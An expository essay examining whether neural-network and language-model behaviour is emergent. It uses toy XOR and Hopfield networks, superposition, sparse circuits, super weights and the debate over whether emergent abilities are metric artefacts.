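|---|---|---|
| No unit has the property | True | True |
| No unit is indispensable | False | True |
| No unit's description explains the behaviour | True | True |

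The first claim holds for the XOR network because no single unit can compute XOR from the inputs. It holds for the memory because a unit without neighbours always has a weighted sum of zero, so it keeps its value even if that value is wrong.

The second claim is false of the XOR network. Without hidden unit 1, the output is always 0. Without hidden unit 2, the network computes ordinary "or", and without the output unit there is no output. Hidden unit 2 detects that both inputs are on, and its signal prevents one wrong answer because of how it is connected to the output unit. Removing it leaves three of the four answers correct, but this doesn't mean that the unit contains a quarter of XOR.

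Whether a unit is indispensable also depends on whether the network has spare copies of it. Suppose the network has two copies of each hidden unit, with a weight of 1 from each copy of hidden unit 1 to the output unit and a weight of −2 from each copy of hidden unit 2. The network still computes XOR, even if it loses any one hidden unit. Each hidden unit is now dispensable, but none can compute XOR by itself. A unit can also be dispensable because it does nothing. Rumelhart and colleagues often gave networks more hidden units than they needed and found that the trained networks left some of them unused.

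The third claim holds in both networks because the explanation has to include the connections. All six units in the memory follow the same rule, and they would follow it in a memory for any other pattern. For example, if all the weights were +1, the same units would restore six values of +1. In the XOR network, the weights and threshold of hidden unit 2 explain when it fires, but not why its firing silences the output.

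A description of a single unit doesn't explain how the network computes XOR, even if it includes the unit's outgoing connections. Hidden unit 2 connects to the output unit with a weight of −1, but the effect of that connection depends on the output unit's threshold and on what hidden unit 1 contributes. Explaining XOR therefore requires describing the whole network.

The third claim is not true of every behaviour, however. Hidden unit 2 alone computes "both inputs are on", and its two weights and threshold fully explain how. If that were the network's task, one unit would be the whole explanation. We therefore have to show separately for each behaviour that a single unit cannot explain it, because the network having many units is not enough to establish this.

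### Swapping units with and without their connections

Wimsatt's test is whether a property of a whole survives when the parts change places. For a network, the result depends on whether the connections move with the units. If the two hidden units in the XOR network swap places and take all their connections with them, the network behaves as before, since it is the same network drawn differently. If the connections stay where they were, the unit with the threshold of 1.5 gets the weight of 1 and the unit with the threshold of 0.5 gets the weight of −1, so the output is always 0.

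Wimsatt finds something similar in amplifiers that are wired partly side by side, where clusters can change places as long as each stays intact. In a network, moving a unit with its connections only changes the order in which the units are listed. A layer of ten hidden units can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, all of which describe the same network. Passing this version of the test therefore doesn't make XOR aggregative. XOR fails the version that tests organisation, in which the connections stay in place.

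The memory gives a different result, because its units all follow the same rule and its organisation is entirely in its weights. If we swapped the devices at positions 1 and 2 but left the connections in place, the memory would still restore the same pattern. Swapping the connections instead would make it restore the pattern with its first two values swapped.

The memory also fails the condition on splitting. Suppose we cut every connection between units 1 to 3 and units 4 to 6. If two of the first three units have wrong values, the third changes to fit them, and that half settles into its stored pattern with every value reversed. The intact memory would have corrected both errors. Unlike the tornado cut into quarters, the memory recovers this ability once we restore the old weights.

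Wimsatt also reports the ecologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, one can specify each part fully by studying it alone. The parts affect the signals that pass through the system, but not how other parts respond to a given signal. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together and may be hard even to separate. The XOR network is composed, because each unit's response to any input is known in advance. A trained network develops more like an evolved system, since training adjusts each weight in light of the others. But once training has stopped, its units still fit Levins's description of a composed system.

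### From parcels of air to units

The comparison between a tornado and a network can now be made point by point.

| Tornado | Network |
|---|---|
| Parcel of air | Unit |
| Flow and pressure at one moment | Activations |
| Effect of flow and pressure on neighbouring parcels | Weighted connections |
| Vortex | Computing XOR or restoring a pattern |

The memory fits this scheme better than the XOR network does. Each unit in the memory keeps its value because of the other units' values, much as each parcel of air in a tornado keeps circling because of the other parcels. Both the memory and the tornado can lose a part without much harm. Units in the XOR network don't support each other this way, because signals never return to the units that sent them. Hopfield attributed all his interesting results to strong connections that run backward as well as forward.

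The comparison also fails when parts are swapped. A tornado persists when similar parcels of air replace its own, but a trained unit generally cannot take another's place, because the two have different weights. Training produces some of this difference. Rumelhart and colleagues found that if all the weights start out equal, the hidden units receive identical corrections and can never become different. The researchers therefore started with small random weights, and training turned these slight differences into different roles.

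A second difference is that the network can restore its pattern after all activity stops. In a tornado, the flow and pressure are both the current state of the air and the means by which the parcels affect one another, so if the air stops, nothing remains that could start it turning again. In a network these are separate: the activations are the current state, and the weights determine how the units affect one another. One can erase all the activations in the six-unit memory, switch off the computer and later load the same weights, and the memory will still restore its pattern. The stored pattern is also a state of lowest energy in the model, so it persists without a continual push, whereas a tornado needs its storm to keep driving it.

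The most important difference for explanation is that training selects for a function. A program changes the weights because the network's output was wrong, so the task partly explains the weights of a trained XOR network. We can therefore reasonably ask what a hidden unit contributes to the task, and say that the two networks that got stuck failed at it. No similar process adjusts the air in a storm to make a better tornado, so a supercell that produces no tornado has not failed in the same sense.

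Even so, not everything in a network is there because it serves a purpose. Hopfield used a formula to choose weights that would make certain patterns stable in his memory network, but the formula also made their mirror images stable. Someone who looked only at the weights of the six-unit memory could not tell which pattern its designer had meant to store and which was the mirror image.

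## A language model: how far single neurons explain what it does

A reader can work out how the three-unit network computes XOR from its weights. A language model also consists of units and weights, but it can have billions of weights, and training leaves no record of what each one is for. To explain how the model answers a question, researchers have to find out which parts matter, and single neurons are the obvious place to start.

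A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The model's current state at each position in the text is a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. Some layers contain ordinary units, or neurons, and others contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones.

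### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Much of this research began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported on thousands of hours of studying neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that the basic parts of a network are features, patterns of activity across units that stand for something identifiable, such as a curve or a dog's head. They also proposed that features connected by weights form circuits, and they called these claims speculative.

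Some features turned out to be single neurons. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors, each responding to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated a picture of a curve, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next one started. They also set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their explanation of how the originals work, and it behaved much like the originals. This is better evidence than recordings of the neurons' activity alone, because it tests whether the explanation is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

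Other neurons respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images that made it fire strongly, the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a feature that cats and cars share. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them affects 25 pairs of meanings, so nobody can tell what the weight is for by looking at it.

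Olah and colleagues suggested that the network spreads features across neurons so it can represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

### Three features in two units

A small example shows how superposition works. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and has to keep track of three features. It can give each feature its own direction in a plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

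feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is unit 1's activation, and the second is unit 2's. If several features are present, their pairs add together. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's pair, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

If only feature 2 is present, its total is (−0.5)² + 0.87², which is about 1. Features 1 and 3 both have totals of −0.5, which become zero. The next layer therefore gets the right answer for all three features.

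| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, the readings identify the right ones but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the layer seems to contain none of them.

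The scheme works best when features are rare. Suppose each of the three features is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The scheme fails when two or more occur together, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. If the layer instead gave each unit one feature and ignored the third, it would miss that feature 100 times in 10,000. If each feature were present half the time, both schemes would fail half the time. Most features in language are rare, since few sentences mention any particular bridge or programming error. Large layers can also represent more features, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another and so hardly interfere.

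Neither unit in the example stands for a single feature. An activation of −0.5 in unit 1 could mean feature 2 or feature 3. Removing a unit is therefore not the same as removing a feature. Switching off unit 2 doesn't change the reading when only feature 1 is present, but it makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress features in this way. When features were common, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at regular angles to one another. The experiments showed that training can produce superposition, but not how much of the confusion in large models comes from it.

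### Recovering features and tracing them

Researchers usually recover features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of a layer in the first. It has many more units than that layer, often millions, and is trained to reconstruct the layer's activations while using only a few of its units at a time. In the example above, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have three units, one for each direction. Researchers label each recovered feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

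Attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace how features lead to an answer. Researchers replace some of the model's layers with a substitute built from features, give the modified model a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph can show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

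The substitute only approximates the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that attribution graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. They also say that researchers have to draw a separate graph for each prompt, because the connections between features are too noisy to interpret in general. Earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoders contained thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues worry that such circuits may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features and not just what the model does.

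Sometimes more than one such choice fits. A language model that breaks text into lines has to track how many characters it has used. Researchers can describe this count either as a set of separate features, each active for a range of lengths, or as a single quantity that varies along a curve.

### Models with few connections

Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the tangle. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

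The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They froze components at their average activation and kept those that the task needed. A successful circuit had to give the right token a typical probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

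One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. One neuron in the first layer activates at any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation if the mark is double and a negative one if it is single.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

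The first neuron does not distinguish the two kinds of mark, the second does not carry its signal to the end of the text, and the attention head has nothing to copy without these neurons. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits still did the tasks when they froze everything else, and that freezing only the circuits severely damaged performance. The few components in each circuit are therefore together necessary and sufficient for the task, though no single one explains the result.

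A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and the model closes two brackets if the average is high. This is an unreliable way to count because two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and so does one among five. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in the complete sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability, so the finding applies beyond the isolated circuit.

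Much remains unexplained even in these small models. Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers only 9 of them. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

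A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also raised a question about the search method used to find them. It applied the search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when" in sentences where neither word made sense. The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 components.

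In another test, the circuit had to pick the pronoun that matched the first of two names. All the examples used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that did not match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the original model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they did the task in a different way from the model.

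The replication deleted components by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average, which may be less misleading. The replication's criticism also applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. It affects the bracket circuit less than most, because a prediction based on that circuit held for the complete model. A circuit that only reproduces the answers it was selected for is much weaker evidence of how the model works.

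One component can also do different jobs on different inputs, so *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* tests whether researchers can understand single weights across all the training data, not just within one task.

### A shared workspace

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared store whose contents they can all use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in language models, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

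For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which small change in the model's state would most increase its tendency to produce that token, immediately or later, on average over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction for every token at each layer. They then approximated the model's state at a given moment as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They call the part of the state that this sum captures the J-space component.

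In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active. When the researchers replaced it with an equal amount of the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They tested whether other parts of the state could do the same. They recorded the model's state for many concepts and split each record into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much the numbers vary. They scaled the two parts to the same size and used each separately to swap one concept for another.

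| What they swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space component | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The last figure fell to zero when they prevented the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers. Once the J-space is fixed, changing the remainder makes almost no difference to what the model names. In Franklin and Robertson's terms, the J-space comes close to screening off the remainder from the reported answer.

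Each direction in the J-space is a pattern across a whole layer's state, so this result supports the claim that single units are often too small to explain a behaviour. It also shows that researchers can find these larger patterns, change them and predict the effects.

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's state at any layer, although a small part of the state can have a large effect on behaviour. Even so, much of the model's behaviour does not depend on the J-space. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex forms of reasoning. The method detects only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. *J-Space*, an independent article, reproduces a small example on an openly available model but does not cover the main experiments.

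### Single units and weights with large effects

The effects of some single units are hard to reconcile with the idea that everything is spread across the network. *What One Neuron Knows* describes work by David Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. They found a unit associated with trees, and removing it reduced the number of trees in the pictures by 53.3 per cent. In a network that classifies photographs of scenes, removing the unit or units most closely associated with particular categories reduced accuracy by an average of 53 per cent.

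The tree unit was important but not essential, because nearly half the trees remained without it. It affected whether trees appeared, but a single activation can hardly specify the shape of every branch, so other units must have generated most of each tree.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines a single neuron that helps a language model name capitals. Changing this neuron's activation could make the model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In most of the examples with other states, the model likewise named the state instead of its capital. Because the neuron does the same job for many states, it cannot be what selects Austin in particular. It explains the step from a state to its capital only together with other parts of the model that carry information about which state it is.

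In other studies, removing a few neurons disabled the entire model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports tests of 21 language models, including one with 72 billion weights that collapsed after the removal of three neurons. The paper counts 1.1 billion neurons in that model, but that would leave only about 65 weights for each, so it must use "neuron" more broadly than most researchers do. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that removing four neurons was enough in LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes pictures as well as text. Removing four randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing.

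In the most extreme case, removing a single weight destroys a model's ability to produce sensible text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such weights and named them super weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Removing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion weights, raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so it was doing little better than guessing at random. Its score on multiple-choice questions fell much less, from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. In a smaller version of the model, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 and the score fell to 27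 per cent, when guessing would give about 25.

Three other models collapsed in the same way. In five further models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect, so a large weight is not necessarily a super weight. Those five models may still have super weights elsewhere, because Subramanian and colleagues chose the weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that produce unusually large activations. Subramanian and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that the phenomenon is not universal.

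Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve the two OLMo models by training only these important weights. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers of the smaller model, accuracy rose from about 61 to 64 per cent. The weights that an ability depends on are therefore not necessarily good ones to train to improve it.

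The reason seems to be that super weights do the same thing for every text. They produce very large activations, and earlier research found that such activations stay nearly constant whatever the input. A nearly constant activation cannot explain why the model writes "Austin" in one case and "Sacramento" in another. Similarly, the transistors that all three games needed in Jonas and Kording's processor did not explain any of the games.

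The three claims about single units therefore get different answers. The table applies them to four of these results.

| Part | Has the ability by itself? | Is it needed? | Does it explain the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree unit | No | Partly, since nearly half the trees remain | Only part of why trees appear |
| Neuron for naming capitals | No | It affects most of the answers tested | One step |
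| Super weights | No | Yes, in five models | No |
| Quotation circuit | Yes, for this task | Yes | Yes, for this task |

"No single neuron explains what the network does" is mostly well supported for complex behaviour. "No single neuron matters" is false.

### Whether interpretability overlooks emergence

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a language model's abilities come from cooperation among its neurons and are not reducible to any of them. When a network learns to recognise cats, for example, the ability belongs to the whole network and is spread across its weights. He claims that we cannot analytically infer a model's abilities from the behaviour of every individual neuron, or the neurons' behaviour from the model's abilities. He compares this to Bedau's "only by simulation", and says that the only way to find out what abilities a network will have is to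 make them occur. He therefore considers mechanistic explanation an unsatisfactory goal.

He is right that the ability is not in any one neuron, but what follows from "the behaviour of every individual neuron" depends on whether that includes the connections between neurons. Without them, nobody can infer the network's abilities, just as nobody can infer an amplifier's output without knowing the order of its stages. If the connections are included, the model's response to any input follows, and a computer works out that response whenever someone uses the model.

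For most abilities of a large model, nobody can predict what the model will do without running it. But Gao and colleagues predicted from a circuit that long lists would cause errors in their model, without first running it on long lists. In that case at least, knowing the parts and their connections led to a correct conclusion about the whole.

Havlík's other main evidence is that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. He cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as choosing all the initial weights afresh. This makes it hard to predict which network training will produce. It says little about whether anyone can explain the finished network, just as meteorologists can explain why a tornado keeps turning without being able to predict which storm will produce one. (The sudden appearance of abilities in larger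 models, which Havlík also discusses, is a separate matter.)

Some critics also complain that interpretability researchers overlook emergence by studying one circuit at a time, which they compare to trying to understand how water flows by examining a few molecules. They recommend studying models at several levels at once, as psychologists and neuroscientists do with people. This is sensible advice, because an account of the quotation circuit leaves out most of its components' connections, and circuits that work separately may interfere with one another. But the complaint is less convincing as an objection to circuits in general, because a circuit describes how components interact. Physicists explain how water flows in a similar way, by describing how its molecules attract and push one another.

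In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook defend the search for mechanisms in trained networks, which they want researchers to treat more like organisms than ordinary machines. Researchers would break a behaviour into smaller functions, locate the parts that carry them out, and work out how those parts operate together. Kästner and Crook warn that the relevant parts will often be circuits or patterns spread across many units, rather than neurons or layers. They aim to understand the whole system and think reductionist methods are compatible with that aim.

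One example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary testing had not predicted this. Researchers then found neurons in the model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

A defender of mechanisms can say that if single neurons don't explain what the model does, that only shows that neurons are the wrong parts. Superposition is a specific reason to believe this. In the two-unit example, the three directions are not hard to interpret, even though each unit is. Wimsatt made a similar point about genes, whose combinations are easier to predict if one treats whole chromosomes as the parts.

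Researchers could give this reply after every failure, so they also need a way to tell the right parts from the wrong ones. A proposed circuit should predict what the complete model does in cases researchers didn't use to find the circuit, and changing its parts should change the behaviour in the expected way. The bracket circuit passes the first test, but many of the pronoun circuits in the replication fail it.

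### From "no single neuron" to "no explanation by parts"

A description of several neurons and their connections can explain a model's behaviour even when no single neuron's description does. For example, none of the quotation circuit's 12 components explains on its own how the model closes a quotation, but all 12 with their 9 connections do.

The inference also assumes that neurons are the only parts available. Features are built out of the activations of neurons, much as a parcel of air consists of molecules, so explaining a behaviour by features still explains it by parts and their interactions. A feature spread over a thousand units can itself be seen as a macro-property, and in that sense an explanation by features concedes the emergentist's point. Such features are good candidates for weak emergence, because they depend entirely on the units yet support predictions that single units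 do not. But this kind of emergence gives researchers something to look for and does not prevent them from explaining the model.

A stronger argument would need the additional premise that every accurate account of the behaviour is nearly as long as a complete list of the model's weights. If that were true, an explanation by parts would still exist, but nobody could understand it. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

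The researchers' two circuits are slight evidence of how quickly the difficulty could grow. The central components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and components the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. Two circuits from different models are too few to establish a trend, and both tasks are far simpler than answering a question about Texas.

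## Sudden abilities in language models: whether "emergent" explains anything

The explanation of the quotation circuit lists its parts and connections, and researchers can test the explanation by changing them. People also call abilities emergent without identifying any parts or connections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, objected to this in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He had often heard people say that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon, as if that explained it. He thinks that someone who learns this can make no new predictions about how minds behave, and that the word satisfies curiosity without explaining how minds work.

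Yudkowsky objects to "emergence" as an explanation in its own right, but he accepts the verb "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, which quantum electrodynamics describes in detail. He also complains that the usual definition of emergence, high-level behaviour that arises from many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark.

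### The substitution test

Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking what is lost. For example, "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "human intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing". Both sentences fit the same observations of how people think, so "emergent" explains nothing in this example.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies the same test to "quicksort is a recursive algorithm" by replacing "recursive" with "magical". Quicksort is recursive because it sorts a list by splitting it and applying the same procedure to each piece. The replacement loses this information, although nobody could write the program from the word "recursive" alone. A word can therefore be informative without being an explanation, but "emergent", unlike "recursive",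 has no agreed definition.

Once "emergent" is defined, replacing it with "magical" changes the meaning of a claim. In Wimsatt's sense, calling a rock pile's stability emergent implies that the same rocks might topple if stacked differently, but calling it magical does not.

### Classifying, excluding and predicting

Some defenders of the term "emergent" say it was meant to classify phenomena, not explain them. "Infectious" works this way in medicine. A doctor who knows that a disease is infectious does not yet know which germ causes it, but knows to look for a germ rather than a vitamin deficiency. For "emergent" to be similarly useful, it has to exclude something, and one proposal is that it excludes central control. Market prices would then be emergent, unlike prices set by a ministry. This distinction would keep a biologist from searching an ant colony for a leader. It is less useful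 for tornadoes, since nobody suspects that one parcel of air directs the others.

Another reply is that the word rules out explanation by a single component. According to the LessWrong post, if consciousness emerges from the brain, no neuron is conscious to any degree, so finding a conscious neuron would refute the claim. A commenter pointed out that this definition would also make a brain's weight emergent, like the weight of the pile of grain. Another commenter gave the better example of a home-built computer, which a faster processor won't improve if the processor doesn't fit the socket. But that prediction comes from knowing how the parts interact, not from knowing that no part can run the computer's software alone.

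The best reply to the charge that emergence is an empty idea is that particular accounts of it make claims that can turn out false. Broad's claim about chemical compounds, for example, lost most of its support once quantum mechanics explained the chemical bond. Yudkowsky later complained, fairly, that each defender gives the word a different meaning. Wimsatt, for instance, counts the output of an amplifier chain as emergent, but Broad would not. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to say which account they mean.

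A comment on the LessWrong post *The Reality of Emergence* distinguishes two claims. The modest claim, which is hard to deny, is that at least one possible system of a hundred billion neurons is conscious. The ambitious claim is that most such systems are, because consciousness appears once a system is complex enough. If that were true, building an artificial mind would mainly require enough computing power. The tornado is a reason for caution, since almost no arrangement of the same air is a tornado.

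### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. They measured size by the number of weights and the amount of computation used in training.

This definition compares different models, whereas the accounts in earlier sections relate one system to its own parts. A property can be emergent in one sense but not the other. The six-unit memory corrects errors through interactions among its units, but this ability doesn't require a large network. A kilogram weight is found only in larger piles of grain, but interactions among the grains contribute nothing to it. The pile fails to meet the 2022 definition only because its weight is predictable.

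Addition was a prominent example of a sudden ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three models' scores on three-digit sums: 1 per cent with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. Another example was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

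Wei and colleagues also found that some techniques helped only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers only if it had more than roughly 100 billion weights. They cautioned that such thresholds are not fixed, because a smaller model trained on better data might acquire the same ability.

### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way researchers score answers can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that it counts as right only if every token is right, and that errors are independent. Raising the accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.95 then changes the score as follows:

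0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Accuracy per token has risen by less than a fifth, but the share of correct answers has risen from 11 to 60 per cent. If the researchers had counted wrong tokens instead, they would have seen the average fall from 2 to 0.5 per answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size through the loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right token. They assume the loss falls smoothly as models grow. The table shows an invented case where the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

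| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The scores in the fourth column rise late, but not all at once. The rise looks like a jump mainly if researchers skip model sizes. Someone who tested only the first, second and last models would see scores of about 0, 2 and 61 per cent. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden, because the smallest model would usually get none of a hundred questions right and seem to lack the ability altogether.

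The addition scores have a similar gap, since the model that scored 80 per cent was thirteen times as large as the one that scored 8 per cent. If every sum had a three-digit answer and errors in each digit were independent, the three scores would correspond to accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent per digit. By that measure, the models improved faster per doubling in size before the apparent jump than during it. These assumptions are crude, because a mistake in carrying can spoil several digits, but the calculation shows how much the apparent suddenness depends on the scoring.

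Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but used more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

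Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced all the jumps in language models, and the researchers say explicitly that they do not rule out real ones.

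### What the metric argument leaves open

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They noted that scoring by exact match can hide gradual progress, and that on six tasks the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model does not have to get a long string of tokens right.

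Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over a whole test jumps only if models start getting many questions right at about the same size. Their explanation therefore also depends on the questions being similarly difficult for the models.

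They replaced this scoring with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps they examined disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score can improve even if a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose a test has four options per question, with the right answers spread evenly among the positions. One model always puts all its probability on the first option, and another always gives each option 25 per cent. Adding up the squared errors for each question gives the first model an average score of 1.5 and the second 0.75, where lower is better. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model's probabilities depend on which answer is right.

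This is a good objection to treating a smooth Brier curve as proof of gradual learning. In a passage Havlík quotes, the same paper concludes that some abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains when continuous metrics are used. If so, some jumps are not just effects of scoring. But they are still relations between two measures of a model's performance, and they don't show how its parts interact.

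A jump that comes from strict scoring can also matter in practice. A ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model that goes from getting 11 per cent of numbers entirely right to 60 per cent has become much more useful. The metric argument challenges the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump. Predictability matters for safety because researchers worried that larger models might acquire dangerous abilities without warning. Gradual per-token improvement could provide a warning if someone measures it and knows how it relates to the dangerous task.

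Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* quotes Schaeffer as denying there is evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That goes beyond his argument, which is about differences between models of different sizes. Whatever metric is used, the XOR network computes XOR and none of its units can do so alone.

### A new description instead of a jump

Krakauer and colleagues think researchers have been looking at the wrong evidence for emergence. They require at least a coarser description of the system that is shorter than the detailed one and still predicts what the system will do. This requirement resembles the compressibility that Berenstain adds to Bedau's account, and a system can meet it without any sudden change.

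In a language model, the shorter description has to cover what happens inside the network, so test scores alone cannot establish it. Krakauer and colleagues expect at least some of the following conditions to hold:

- Scaling: adding parts produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- Criticality: the organisation changes abruptly, as when water freezes.
- Compression: the system itself uses compressed representations to work better.
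- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements with which it can encode regularities.
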